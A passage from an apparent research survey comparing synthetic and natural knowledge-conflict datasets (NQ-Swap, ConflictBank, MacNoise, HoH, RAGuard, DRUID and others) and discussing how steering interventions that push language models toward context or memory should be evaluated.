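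In other datasets, a language model writes a separate text for each item. Hong, Kim and colleagues (2023) built MacNoise in *Why So Gullible?* by having GPT-4 revise retrieved documents so that they no longer supported the true answer. Each revised document still had to answer the question and stay close to the original length. ConflictQA, from Xie and colleagues' *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (2023), starts from the model's own answer, whether or not it is true, and supplies evidence for a different one. The evidence can therefore be right and the model's memory wrong, whereas Li and colleagues made sure that every answer meant to be false in ParaConflict is false.

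Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built ConflictBank, the largest of these datasets, from 2.9 million Wikidata facts. They replaced one entity in each fact with another of the same type and had Llama-3-70B write supporting evidence in the style of Wikipedia, a book or a news report. One filter removed evidence that did not clearly support the false claim, and another removed evidence that did not contradict the evidence for the original fact. When they tested a model on multiple-choice questions, they kept only the questions it answered correctly both with and without supporting evidence. This is a stricter check of memory than Longpre and colleagues' second step.

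ConflictBank sorts its conflicts into misinformation, temporal and semantic, but its temporal and semantic claims can be true alongside the facts they are meant to contradict. Su and colleagues gave temporal claims a future date to avoid clashing with anything a model has recently learned. One such claim is that Elon Musk is the CEO of Google in 2035, which is compatible with his running Tesla today. The report of Spain's victory, by contrast, records a change that has happened. For semantic conflicts, they gave the subject a new description, so that the text is about a different Elon Musk who studied elsewhere, and both sources could be right.

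### What the procedure fixes in advance

Replacing one entity with another guarantees one short answer from the model's memory and one from the passage. This makes automatic scoring easy and suits methods such as PH3, which compare the probabilities of two particular answers. But entity replacement excludes passages that deny the memorised answer without giving another, and passages that give several answers.

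The edited passage also always contains enough information to answer the question, so these items don't penalize an intervention that makes a model answer from any passage, relevant or not. Lou and colleagues made irrelevant contexts for one of their control directions by pairing each NQ-Swap question with the original passage from the next row. A tester can build items the same way to check whether an intervention leads a model to take answers from irrelevant text.

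Most studies test only facts that the model knows, because a fact it never learned cannot conflict with the passage. Shaier and colleagues also point out that when the model doesn't know a fact, the false answer in the edited passage may be what it already believed. Excluding unknown facts makes the results easier to interpret, but it leaves out the questions on which a model knows little or is unsure, and those are often the reason for giving it a document.

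Finally, the false answer always appears word for word wherever the true answer used to be, so an intervention that only strengthens copying can do well on every dataset described above.

### Faults in the edited passages

Same-type replacement breaks sentences when the types are too broad. One of Longpre and colleagues' edited passages contains the phrase "1000 sq metres farmers" in the United States, because the software classes headcounts and areas alike as numbers. Another contains "His Airness River", where the original answer was Jordan. His Airness is a nickname of the basketball player Michael Jordan, so the software had evidently matched Jordan to the wrong Wikidata entry. Shaier and colleagues cite earlier work in which models scored three to four points lower on passages with conflicting entities, and warn that damaged grammar may explain some such drops.

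Replacing an entity can leave a passage grammatical but self-contradictory. Hong and colleagues found details that didn't match the new name in 27.5% of the entity-replaced documents they checked. In one, the founder of Victoria's Secret changes from Roy Raymond to Patrick Denham, but his wife is still called Gaye Raymond. The Denmark passage has the same problem, because a report of the 2022 final with only the country changed would still describe Lionel Messi lifting the trophy.

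These leftover details affect what the test measures. A model that reads about Messi and answers Argentina may be relying on its memory of the final, or it may be responding to the mismatch between Denmark and the rest of the passage. The score counts both as following memory. An intervention that changes the answer to Denmark may work by making the model ignore the inconsistency, which would be undesirable with real documents.

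Another fault is that items chosen using one model may not create conflicts for another. Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2024), in *LLMs' Reading Comprehension Is Affected by Parametric Knowledge*, wrote 50 items from questions that ChatGPT answered correctly from memory, then also gave them to GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mixtral. If one of those models hasn't learned a fact, the false sentence in the context adds new information instead of contradicting its memory. A model with many such gaps can look better at following context than one that has learned all 50 facts.

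In ParaConflict, with no false text in the prompt, Llama-3-8B named the right founder for 61% of the companies and Gemma-2B for 47%. Llama-2-7B named the right author for 81% of the books, while the newer Llama-3-8B did so for only 56%. Comparing how two models resolve conflicts about books therefore partly measures how many of the books produce a conflict for each model.

Filtering the items separately for each model removes this problem, but then each model is tested on different questions. The filters also vary. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) tests steering on NQ-Swap and MacNoise items where the model still gives the original answer when given the edited passage, and counts a switch to the substitute as success. Lou and colleagues instead keep questions where the model adopts the false answer. With the same model and prompt, the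 two filters would share no NQ-Swap items. Reporting results on the questions that every tested model answers correctly without a passage, alongside results on each model's own set, would allow a direct comparison, though the shared questions would favour famous facts.

### What synthetic conflicts do well

The main advantage of replacing entities is that it isolates a cause. The Germany and Taiwan passages differ only in one name, so if a model answers them differently, the name is responsible. Two genuine newspaper reports that disagree also differ in length, style, date and much else. Lou and colleagues use this advantage of replacement when they compute one of their control directions from the original and edited versions of the same NQ-Swap passages. Both prompts contain a passage of nearly the same length, so that direction can't simply represent the presence of a passage, which is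 the main worry about their usual direction.

*Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) tests a way of storing a passage in a small set of extra weights. It uses two copies of a passage that differ in one fact, with a different made-up value in each. Neither value can come from memory, so if the system's answer changes with the copy, the answer must have come from the passage.

Made-up entities also help separate reading failures from effects of conflict. Basmov and colleagues wrote three versions of each item. One states that Mary Wollstonecraft fought for women's rights, another changes this to immigrants' rights, and the third replaces Wollstonecraft with the Zogloxians, an invented people. All the models scored nearly perfectly on the true and invented versions. On the contradictory version, GPT-3.5 scored below 70%, as did GPT-4 with one of two prompts. The models could evidently read the sentences,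 so the contradiction must have caused the drop.

Synthetic conflicts are also easy to produce in large numbers. ConflictBank contains 553,117 questions, but *MAGIC* (Lee, Lee and Kim, 2025) reports that only 103 items remained after removing duplicates from WikiContradict, a collection of real contradictions that Wikipedia editors had tagged. With 103 items, the standard error of an accuracy near 50% is about five percentage points, too large to detect many of the differences between interventions. Fitting a method requires more items, separate from those used for testing.

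The edit also makes answers easy to score, because the tester already knows that the United States fought Germany, not Taiwan, and which source each answer came from. The labels can still be wrong, since the software occasionally replaces a name with an alias, and facts go out of date. Hinton left Google in 2023, for example, so the memorised answer in the CounterFact example is no longer true either. But a tester can find and remove such items far more easily than they can settle a real dispute.

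Training on swapped passages may also help with unedited text. After Longpre and colleagues added such passages to the training data, accuracy on original passages rose from 32.9% to 40.0% for Natural Questions items with unfamiliar answers, and from 21.4% to 25.8% on NewsQA. Recognising swapped names can't explain these gains, because the test passages contained none. However, the gains are in ordinary reading and don't show that the model handles genuine conflicts better.

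### Whether rewriting repairs the faults

Having a language model rewrite the passage corrects many of the visible errors. Hong and colleagues checked a sample of 146 documents that GPT-4 had altered for MacNoise and found no mismatched details. GPT-4 had made small edits around the new answer in 45% of them and largely rewritten another 22%. In 9% it had added sentences to justify the false answer. (*ConflictScore* (2026) notes that the MacNoise paper reports no measure of agreement between annotators.)

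Documents rewritten by GPT-4 were also more misleading than those with replaced entities. Hong and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 five retrieved documents per question, so this was partly a test of inter-context conflict. The model answered 50.4% of questions correctly when all the documents were genuine. When the researchers altered 35% of the documents, its accuracy fell to 22.7% with entity replacement and to 16.0% with GPT-4's rewriting.

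But rewriting leaves its own traces. Hong and colleagues trained a detector to recognise altered documents, using examples rewritten by GPT-3.5, and tested it on documents rewritten by GPT-4. It found between 63% and 69% of them, and at least 96% of the documents it flagged were altered. It may have recognised the style of machine-written text, since a language model had written all the altered documents and none of the originals. It can't have compared documents with one another, because it reads each one separately. It probably didn't rely on factual knowledge either, because the question-answering model it belongs to got only 12% of the questions right without documents. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that MacNoise can still count as synthetic. A steering direction fitted on human originals and machine-written rewrites could pick up the same difference in style.

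Tests that use rewritten documents do not make the older entity-replacement tests unnecessary. Hong and colleagues trained detectors on entity-replaced documents, on rewritten documents and on both, and concluded that a detector has to train on both kinds to handle both.

Lee and colleagues try to avoid these problems by altering facts before any text exists. They begin with a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between entities, and take one fact along with up to 15 links around it. A language model proposes links that contradict the fact but fit its surroundings, and human reviewers discard the trivial or incoherent ones. Another model then turns the original and altered graphs into two passages. The model that creates the conflict is given the neighbouring facts, so it may be able to avoid leftovers like Gaye Raymond.

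This method can also produce indirect contradictions. In one example, the original graph places the municipality of Novo Jardim in the Brazilian state of Tocantins. In the altered graph, Tocantins borders the state of Mato Grosso, which contains Novo Jardim. Detecting the conflict requires knowing that a municipality lies in only one state. Five models detected an average of 65% of the conflicts in MAGIC, compared with 70% in WikiContradict. Although the MAGIC conflicts were harder to detect, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Lee and colleagues used as a judge, rated the passages less natural than real Wikipedia text (4.08 out of 5, against 4.39) and less realistic (4.26, against 4.72).

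MAGIC contains only inter-context conflicts, and its task is to find the contradiction between two passages. Testing a trust intervention with it would require confirming that the model knows the original fact, then showing it only the altered passage. Lee and colleagues checked this knowledge for part of the dataset, counting a fact as known if the model answered a question about it correctly in at least four of five attempts. The wording of the test question would also matter. If it asks which state contains Novo Jardim, the model can again copy the answer, Mato Grosso, from the passage. If it asks whether Novo Jardim is in Tocantins, the answer is yes according to the model's memory and no according to the passage, which contains no phrase the model could copy as its answer.

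## Collecting conflicts from outdated facts, misinformation and contested claims

Natural conflicts, unlike synthetic ones, require the tester to establish that the text contradicts the model's memory, and then which of the two is true. The right response depends on which is true. When the Brussels Times reports that Spain has won the World Cup, a model that would otherwise answer Argentina should follow the report. When a passage repeats a falsehood, the model should keep its own answer. When a passage gives one side of an unresolved dispute, the model should report both sides. These responses assume that the user wants to know what is true. If the user asks what an article claims, the model should give the article's answer in every case.

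### Outdated facts

Ordinary reading-comprehension datasets contain many passages that contradict a model, because models answer many of the questions wrongly from memory. To collect these cases, Kortukov and colleagues ask a model each question without its passage and discard the questions it answers correctly. They then use a second model, which judges whether one text implies another, to discard questions where the passage is compatible with the first model's answer, for example because the answer is only too broad. Each remaining question has a wrong answer from memory and a real passage that corrects it. For example, a model answers that Nikola Tesla caught malaria in 1873, but the passage says cholera. Of 12,836 Natural Questions items, the filter keeps 6,916 for Llama-2-7B and 4,996 for the stronger Mixtral-8x7B.

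Most of these items are mistakes rather than outdated facts. The correct answer about Tesla's illness has not changed since 1873, so the model either learned the wrong answer or guessed. A model may give up a guess more readily than an answer that was true for years and appeared throughout its training data. These models kept their memorised answers at most 6.2% of the time, but they may keep them more often on a question such as who holds the World Cup.

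The same experiments suggest one reason genuine updates could be harder. Depending on the dataset, Llama-2-7B's wrong memorised answer appeared in 5% to 28% of all passages, but in 32% to 88% of the passages after which the model kept that answer. For example, the memorised answer to a question about the main performer at the Super Bowl 50 halftime show is Beyoncé, but according to the passage, Coldplay headlined with Beyoncé as a guest.

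To check that the mention itself was responsible, Kortukov and colleagues inserted the model's memorised wrong answer into every prompt after the words "Unrelated text". This raised the share of Natural Questions items on which Llama-2-7B kept that answer from 1.4% to 12.5%. Blanking out the naturally occurring mentions lowered the share to 0.7% but did not improve accuracy, so some of these cases were probably just reading errors. Adding the same line to a set of swapped passages is an easy way to test whether an intervention still works when the old answer is present.

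Real updates often mention the old answer. Kortukov and colleagues checked this on FreshQA, a set of questions whose answers change over time, each with a link to a web page with the current answer. Depending on the model, the answer it gave from memory appeared on the page for 23% to 34% of the questions, and 44% to 62% of those answers were wrong.

Scoring that accepts only exact matches can add correct answers to a collection of model errors. For example, it marks "three" wrong where the dataset has "3". When Kortukov and colleagues scored answers this way and skipped the second filter, Llama-2-7B appeared to keep 7.3% of its wrong answers on Natural Questions instead of 1.4%. They also read 100 of Mixtral's answers that counted as neither the memorised answer nor the correct one. In 42 cases the answer only had the wrong format, in 10 it was another correct answer, and in 13 the dataset's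 label was wrong. An intervention that changes how a model phrases its answers could therefore change the score without changing which source the model follows.

Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *DYNAMICQA*, tried to select facts that change in the real world. They took about 14,000 questions built on Wikidata and counted how many times editors had changed each fact there. They classed facts with more than one edit as temporal and facts with none as static, which gave them 2,495 temporal questions and a sample of 2,500 static ones. Each question comes with a snippet from the current Wikipedia page on its subject. To produce a conflict, they replaced the answer in the snippet with a similar entity. The facts were chosen using real edit histories, but the conflicts are entity substitutions like those in NQ-Swap, and a model that follows the altered snippet gives a false answer.

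Llama-2 switched to the snippet's answer in 78% of static cases and 61% of temporal ones. (These figures combine original and altered snippets.) Marjanović and colleagues concluded that the facts most in need of updating are the hardest to update with retrieved text. Fierro and colleagues had reported the opposite for MuLan, a dataset that also separates changing facts from fixed ones. Dey, Ounis and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Conflicts in LLMs*, examined the disagreement by applying each team's method to the other's data. One of the measures was the coherent persuasion score from DynamicQA. It samples several answers with and without the passage, groups answers that mean the same, and averages the distance between the groups:

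$$CP = \frac{1}{RU}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\sum_{u=1}^{U} \mathrm{KL}(p_r, p_u).$$

Here $R$ and $U$ are the numbers of groups without and with the passage, $p_r$ and $p_u$ are the groups' average word probabilities, and KL measures how far apart two distributions are. Passages moved Llama-2's answers slightly less on temporal facts than on static ones in DynamicQA (6.61 against 6.86), but more in MuLan (7.12 against 5.95). The other two models showed the same reversal. The score measures how far a passage moves the answers, not whether they move to what it states, so it isn't a source-following rate. Dey and colleagues used the same measure on both datasets, so the reversal must come from the data.

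They trace it partly to DynamicQA's use of repeated edits to identify temporal facts. A film's director does not change, but editors may have changed that entry repeatedly just to separate two films with the same title. MuLan instead selects kinds of fact that can change with time. In their corrected scores for DynamicQA, Llama-2 answered 18% of the temporal questions correctly without a passage, so most of the altered snippets contradict an answer that was already wrong. MuLan's contexts are artificial, like DynamicQA's altered snippets, and use sentences that open with "Imagine that", so neither dataset tests how a model responds to a real update.

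For *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) compared monthly copies of Wikipedia, starting with June and July 2024, and collected the old and new versions of sentences that had changed. A small model, trained on 2,000 sentence pairs that three annotators had checked, removed edits that changed only the wording, with 96.8% accuracy. A language model then wrote a question for each remaining pair, with a current and an outdated answer, and the two sentences served as evidence for those answers. By November 2024 the benchmark had 96,124 questions. An edit may also correct a mistake, in which case the "outdated" answer was never true, but the newer sentence is still the better one to follow.

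HoH tests inter-context conflict, because the prompt can contain both the current and the outdated passage. Each passage is dated, and the model is instructed to prefer the most recent information. The table compares prompts containing one current and two irrelevant passages with prompts that also contain one outdated passage. An answer counts as harmful if it is wrong or misleading, so replies that admit uncertainty are not counted.

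| Model | Correct, no outdated passage | Correct, one outdated passage | Harmful, no outdated passage | Harmful, one outdated passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 93.0% | 80.8% | 4.3% | 14.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 89.4% | 68.5% | 4.9% | 19.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 77.2% | 53.7% | 4.1% | 19.9% |

For some models, accuracy depended heavily on the order of the passages. With only the current and the outdated passage in the prompt, Qwen answered 70% of questions correctly when the newer passage came last and 42% when it came first. Llama-3.1-70B did better when the newer passage came first (90%) than when it came last (75%). If a test always puts the newer passage in the same position, a model that favors that position could appear to favor recent information. Ouyang and colleagues warn that their outdated passages are earlier versions of the same article and so closely resemble the current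 ones, whereas outdated pages on the web come from many sources.

HoH could test context against memory if testers showed only the current passage, and only for questions that the model answers from memory with the outdated answer. Which questions qualify depends on when the model's training data end. A model trained in 2026 has probably learned many of the changes made in 2024. For those changes, the outdated passage conflicts with the model's memory, and the model should resist it. Similarly, the genuine report of the 2022 World Cup final conflicts with the memory of a model that knows Spain won in 2026. The report is true, but the model would be wrong to name the reigning champion from it. Labels for outdated facts therefore need a date, and testers have to check them again for each new model.

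### Misinformation

ConflictBank and MacNoise contain false passages that language models were instructed to write. Collecting falsehoods that people published takes more work, because somebody has to find out what is true. To build RAGuard, described in *Worse than Zero-shot?*, Zeng, Gupta and colleagues (2025) used verdicts from the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact on 2,648 claims by US presidential candidates between 2000 and 2024. They kept claims that fitted a plain true or false verdict and left out those with intermediate verdicts such as half true. For each claim, they searched Reddit through Google and kept up to ten posts. The correct response is always PolitiFact's verdict, whatever a post suggests.

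Zeng and colleagues label the posts by their effect on a model. GPT-4 judges the claim after reading a single post. The post counts as supporting if GPT-4's verdict matches PolitiFact's, misleading if it doesn't, and unrelated if GPT-4 considers the post irrelevant to its verdict. Of 16,331 posts, 2,685 are supporting, 1,812 misleading and 11,834 unrelated. This labelling takes little effort and finds the kind of text that causes errors. Zeng and colleagues note that the misleading posts rarely contain an outright falsehood and mislead through framing or omission. As they describe it, the procedure does not compare GPT-4's verdict with the one it would have given before reading the post, so a harmless post could be labelled misleading if GPT-4 was already wrong about the claim.

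Every system tested judged claims less accurately with potentially misleading posts than with no posts, while human annotators coped better. The way the posts were selected contributes to this drop, since a post counts as misleading only because GPT-4 reached the wrong verdict after reading it, and other models are likely to share some of GPT-4's weaknesses. The test is still useful for comparing a model with and without an intervention, because both versions read the same posts.

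With only two possible verdicts, it is also hard to tell whether a model remembers the answer. Suppose it knows a share $k$ of the verdicts and guesses the rest with even odds. Its accuracy without any post is then

$$a = k + \frac{1-k}{2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad k = 2a - 1.$$

Claude 3.5 scored 74.5% without posts. If half of its guesses were right, it knew 49% of the verdicts and guessed another 25.5% correctly, so about a third of its correct answers would be lucky guesses. For OLMo-1B, which scored 56.9%, the share would be about three quarters. A tester who keeps every claim that the model judges correctly would therefore collect many items where the model has no memory of the verdict for a post to contradict. Asking for the verdict several times in different words, as Lou and colleagues do with their factual questions, would remove some of these items.

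False passages written for a dataset avoid this uncertainty but give the model a different task. Zeng and colleagues cite a dataset that replaces the film *Titanic*'s worldwide earnings with another figure. They expect the edit to fool a person as well as a model. A reader who doesn't remember the figure has no reason to doubt the new one, so resisting the passage depends on memory alone. A reader can sometimes resist a slanted Reddit post, however, by noticing what it leaves out. Steering a model towards its memory could help it with the *Titanic* passage, but there is no obvious reason it would help the model notice an omission.

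The two kinds of passage also differ in whether the model can copy its answer from them. The altered *Titanic* passage contains the false figure, but a RAGuard post need not contain the word "true" or "false", so the model has to infer a verdict from it. An intervention that works by strengthening or weakening copying may therefore have little effect on RAGuard, and a tester might wrongly conclude that it doesn't change how much the model relies on context. DRUID, the collection of real claims and web evidence in the CUB benchmark, uses material similar to RAGuard's.

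### Contested claims

Ordinary web searches turn up many contradictions. In *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2024) took questions that an earlier dataset had labelled unambiguous, ran each through Google, and showed annotators up to ten result snippets. About a quarter of the questions had snippets that supported different answers. For example, a search for when Kendrick Lamar's first album came out returned snippets pointing to 2003, 2011 and the end of the 2010s. Liu and colleagues contrast their dataset, QACC, with ConflictingQA, which Wan and colleagues also collected through Google in 2024. ConflictingQA uses deliberately controversial questions and was built to study which features of a text sway a model's answer.

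Other teams started from Wikipedia. *WikiContradict* (Hou, 2024) contains questions that different Wikipedia passages answer in contradictory ways, and a reader has no reason to trust one passage more than another. Marjanović and colleagues built the disputable part of DynamicQA from articles that Wikipedia lists as controversial. They looked for edits that another editor had reversed, and kept those where the two versions differed in a replaceable word or phrase. For ConfRAG, the most recent of these datasets, Yuan, Kong and colleagues (2026) returned to the web and paired each question with an average of 9.6 paragraphs from different sites (*Benchmarking LLM's Capability in Reasoning over Conflicting Web References*).

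*Who's Who* (Pham, Ngo and colleagues, 2024) presents WhoQA, a half-natural case that asks about people and things that share a name. The question "What is George Washington's occupation?" comes with real Wikipedia text about the president, an inventor and a jazz trombonist. The passages are all true and consistent with each other, and the answers conflict only because the question doesn't specify which Washington it is about.

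The datasets differ most in what counts as a correct answer.

| Dataset | Size | Source of the disagreement | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| QACC | 1,510 questions, about 25% with a conflict | Google snippets | The one answer an annotator judged correct |
| DynamicQA, disputable part | 694 questions | Reversed edits to controversial articles | The answer in whichever version the model reads |
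| WikiContradict | 253 items | Contradictory Wikipedia passages | An account of both sides |
| ConfRAG | 1,814 questions, 57.2% with an explicit contradiction | Paragraphs from various websites | All the answers, grouped, with the reasons for them |
| WhoQA | 5,152 questions | Wikipedia pages on namesakes | Every answer that the passages support |

The rate of contradiction is 25% in QACC and 57.2% in ConfRAG. The two datasets use different questions and definitions, so neither figure is a general rate for web searches.

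QACC gives each question a single correct answer, which suits disagreements in which one website is mistaken. But only one annotator chose each answer, and that annotator was not necessarily an expert on the subject. One of the researchers repeated the work on 50 questions and chose the same correct answer as the annotator 88% of the time. Their agreement on whether there was a conflict was moderate (a kappa of 0.615, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The annotators most often justified their choice by saying that most of the snippets supported it. A model could therefore score well by choosing the answer that most snippets support, without assessing any of them, but it would presumably fail where many websites repeat the same mistake.

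GPT-4o mini matched the reference answer exactly on 54.1% of QACC questions without a conflict and 42.5% of those with one. For Claude 3 Sonnet, the figures were 53.1% and 35.8%. Conflict may not explain all of the gap, because the questions in the two groups may differ in difficulty. "How" questions led to conflicts almost 40% of the time, compared with only about 20% for "who" questions.

Liu and colleagues also borrowed Hong and colleagues' idea of training a model to detect altered passages so that it can ignore them. They fine-tuned Phi-3, a 14-billion-parameter model, on QACC, labelling the snippets that supported wrong answers as "perturbed". On questions with conflicts, the model gave the exact reference answer 38.2% of the time, compared with 44.4% after ordinary fine-tuning on the same questions. They attribute the drop to the difference between natural contradictions and swapped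 names. That may be part of the reason, but the test set has only about 200 questions with conflicts, and the detection-trained model also scored slightly lower than the ordinary one on a dataset with swapped names (28.2% against 29.7% when half the contexts were altered). Fine-tuning the model to explain its answer before giving it raised the score on QACC's conflicts to 47.3% and also improved results on the swapped names.

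Scoring is harder when the model should report both sides, because there is no single string to match. WikiContradict (Hou et al.) collected over 3,500 human judgements on answers from five models. Given two contradictory passages, all the models struggled to convey the contradiction, especially when noticing it required reasoning. WikiContradict also introduced an automatic judge, which reached an F-score of 0.8 out of 1. The judge's mistakes could hide a small improvement from an intervention, or make it look like there was one if the intervention changes the style of the answers. ConfRAG divides the task into grouping the passages by answer, covering all the answers, and covering the reasons behind them. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both fell well short on these tasks.

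It is also hard to tell whether a dispute is genuine. An editor may reverse a change because it was vandalism or because it only rephrased the sentence. Marjanović and colleagues removed edits involving anonymous users and edits that barely changed the meaning, then had annotators check the rest. The annotators' agreement was only 0.44 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the researchers acknowledge that some misinformation may remain. A test that mislabels a false claim as a dispute would reward a model for presenting the claim as a respectable view.

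WhoQA avoids this problem because all its answers are true. It also tests reading separately from handling conflict. Pham and colleagues gave each model one passage at a time, then all the passages together, and finally all the passages with a warning that they conflict and worked examples. In the last two conditions, a reply is correct only if it includes every answer.

| Model | One passage | All passages | All passages, with a warning |
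|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 97.8% | 83.8% | 86.1% |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 95.9% | 28.2% | 66.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 97.9% | 36.0% | 58.9% |

The models could read each passage, so the drop must come from having several together. But quite different behaviour can produce the same low score. Pham and colleagues read up to 100 replies per model to questions on which it had missed every answer. GPT-3.5 declined to answer in 99% of them, often pointing out that several people share the name and asking which one the user meant. Qwen1.5-72B declined in only 8% and often picked a single answer. Both kinds of reply score zero, although GPT-3.5's question would help a person looking for the trombonist more than a confident reply about the president would.

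### Why a fixed push cannot suit every kind of conflict

Most trust interventions apply the same adjustment to every item, such as one vector at one strength or one set of scaled heads. But a model has to follow a passage that reports an update, resist one that contains a falsehood, and report both sides of a dispute. No constant preference for one source produces all three responses. A constant preference for context would be enough under Shaier and colleagues' rule that relevant context should always take priority, but that rule is safe only for vetted documents.

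A push can still raise overall accuracy. Let $p$ be the probability that the unmodified model follows the passage on some item. In a simple model of a fixed push, the intervention adds the same amount $s$ to the log-odds of following it, whatever the item:

$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \log\frac{p}{1-p} + s.$$

Suppose, in an invented example, that a model follows each update with probability 80% and each falsehood with probability 40%. With $s = 1$, these probabilities rise to 91.6% and 64.4%. The model becomes more accurate on updates and less accurate on falsehoods, so the change in overall accuracy depends on the number of each.

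| Share of updates | Share of falsehoods | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 78% | 86% |
| 70% | 30% | 74% | 75% |
| 50% | 50% | 70% | 64% |

The push improves accuracy only if updates make up more than about 68% of the conflicts. A developer who tunes it on trusted corrections, such as those of Kortukov and colleagues, would see a clear benefit. Applying the same setting to political posts from Reddit could reduce accuracy, even though the push would work exactly as before.

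In this simplified model, the push never changes how items rank by the language model's inclination to follow the passage. If the language model was more inclined to follow the Brussels Times report than the Denmark passage before the push, it still is afterwards. A fixed push can therefore correct a general bias towards one source, but it can't make the language model better at telling updates from falsehoods. Real interventions don't shift every item by the same amount. For example, Li and colleagues found attention heads whose effect reversed between short and long false passages. Such differences could help on some items, but a method fitted only on swapped passages, which are always false, can't learn from them which real passages deserve trust.

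Disputed claims pose a separate difficulty because the correct reply contains both answers. An intervention that makes one answer more likely than the other does not make a model give both, and a strong one probably makes that less likely. WikiContradict and ConfRAG put both sides in the prompt, so an intervention that favours context does not favour either side. The same is true of HoH's current and outdated passages. Testing a context-against-memory intervention on any of these datasets requires either removing one of the passages first or treating the result as a test of side effects.

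### The push as a control for a separate judge

Developers can reply that a push is meant to steer the model, not to decide what is true, and that a separate check of reliability should determine its direction. A person, a list of approved websites or another model could provide that check. Kortukov and colleagues divide the work in a similar way. They assume that the retrieved document is relevant and correct, and describe checking its quality as a complementary step that a reliable system also needs.

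The reply is a sound defence of building such controls, but it also changes what a test has to measure. A developer who offers a control should show that it makes the model follow whichever source the judge names, on both real updates and real falsehoods, and in both directions. The developer cannot also count higher accuracy on a one-sided dataset as evidence that the model has become more truthful, because the choice of dataset already determined which source was right.

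How much the control is worth depends on the judge. If the judge picks the right source with probability $j$, and the control makes the model follow the chosen source with probability $c$, the model ends up with the right source with probability

$$jc + (1-j)(1-c),$$

assuming that the two kinds of error are independent and that the model always answers from one of the two sources. With a judge that is right 80% of the time and a control that works 90% of the time, the result is 74%. The invented model above was already right on 70% of an even mix of updates and falsehoods without any intervention. Perfecting the control would raise the figure only to 80%, the accuracy of the judge.

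Simple rules for judging sources have not done well on natural conflicts. When Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini only snippets from trusted sources, its score for word overlap with the reference answer fell from 59.3 to 57.5 on questions with conflicts. Ouyang and colleagues changed their search engine to favour recent pages. This reduced the share of questions with outdated documents in the top five results from 88% to about 50%, but the share with documents containing the current answer also fell, from 87% to 70%.

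Ouyang and colleagues also asked models which of the two passages was current and which was outdated. When Llama-3.1-70B classified both correctly, it answered 93% of questions correctly, compared with 25% when it got both wrong. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the figures were 77% and 27%. Some of this difference may arise because clear passages make both classifying and answering easier. A control could help when a model identifies the current passage but still answers incorrectly, which happened on 23% of the questions where Qwen classified both passages correctly and 7% of those where Llama did.

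A judge that finds a passage false can also delete it from the prompt, which requires no control over the model's internals, and the model will then answer from memory. Steering the model towards memory is therefore useful only when the passage has to stay, as when a user wants criticisms of an article (Minder and colleagues' example) or when a long document contains one false sentence. Once a judge has approved a document, steering towards context can help only if the model would otherwise ignore the document. Kortukov and colleagues' results suggest that models seldom ignore real corrections, although the passages in that study rarely report facts that have changed. When a claim is disputed, the judge needs to instruct the model to present both sides, which it cannot do by steering towards memory or context.

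## Checking how closely synthetic conflicts resemble retrieved ones

Natural conflicts take a long time to collect and label, so developers will probably keep fitting interventions to synthetic ones. *Consensus or Conflict?* (2025), which presents a hand-labelled set of natural conflicts, describes them as scarce. It also warns that the method of generating synthetic conflicts biases which types of conflict a dataset contains. A tester who has to use a synthetic set can at least measure how far it differs from the text a search system would return. *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* does this for CounterFact and ConflictQA, and its procedure is worth copying. The paper introduces DRUID, a dataset of real claims and web evidence, and runs Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B on all three datasets.

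### Collecting real evidence for real claims

DRUID consists of 5,490 pairs of a claim and a piece of text that may be relevant to it. The 1,329 claims come from six fact-checking organisations and a dataset of territorial disputes. One claim, for example, is that blood pressure tracking apps can replace a cuff. The team balanced true, half-true and false claims as far as the available claims allowed, and left out any that mentioned a photo or video.

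Each claim has up to five pieces of evidence. One is the fact-checkers' own summary of their article. To find the others, the team took these steps:

1. They searched for the claim on Google and Bing and took the top 20 results from each.
2. They split every page into chunks of up to 200 words and had a ranking model score each chunk for relevance.
3. They kept the four pages with the best chunks, making sure that at least two pieces of evidence per claim predated the claim.
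4. They joined up to three of the best chunks from each page, to a maximum of 300 words.

Two crowd workers then judged whether each piece was relevant and whether it supported or refuted the claim, using only the text they were shown. Their agreement was 0.71, where 1 is perfect, and ranged from 0.50 to 0.80 depending on the source of the claims.

Of the 5,490 pieces, 1,760 refute their claim, 909 support it and 91 are irrelevant. The other 2,730, about half, are relevant but insufficient. For example, a preview of the 2026 World Cup final would be insufficient evidence that Spain won, because it appeared before the match. Some of the insufficient pieces lean one way, but 1,078 are neutral and 410 contradict themselves. The fact-checkers' summaries make up 17% of the dataset and presumably tend to take a side. If none of them were insufficient, 60% of the pieces from web searches would be.

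An intervention that makes a model answer from any passage might do harm on the half of DRUID where passages are insufficient. CounterFact and ConflictQA have no insufficient passages, so tests on them can't reveal this harm.

### How the passages differ

To compare the datasets, the team rewrote the synthetic items as claims with evidence. In CounterFact, the false sentence is both the claim and its supporting evidence, as in the Hinton and BBC example. The refuting evidence is the same sentence with the true answer. In ConflictQA, the claim is an answer that Llama 2 7B gave from memory. The supporting evidence is a passage consistent with that answer, and the refuting evidence is a passage in favor of a different answer.

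The table gives either averages or the percentage of passages with a feature. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the words of a text, so unusual text scores higher.

| Property | CounterFact | ConflictQA | DRUID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of evidence, in characters | 45 | 570 | 745 |
| Length of claim, in characters | 45 | 44 | 89 |
| Share of the claim's words found in the evidence | 93% | 76% | 66% |
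| Evidence repeats the claim word for word | 50% | 6% | 5% |
| Evidence contains a hedging word | 0.06% | 15% | 37% |
| Evidence refers to an outside source | 0% | 27% | 41% |
| Perplexity for Llama | 173 | 8 | 16 |
| Perplexity for Pythia | 113 | 9 | 18 |

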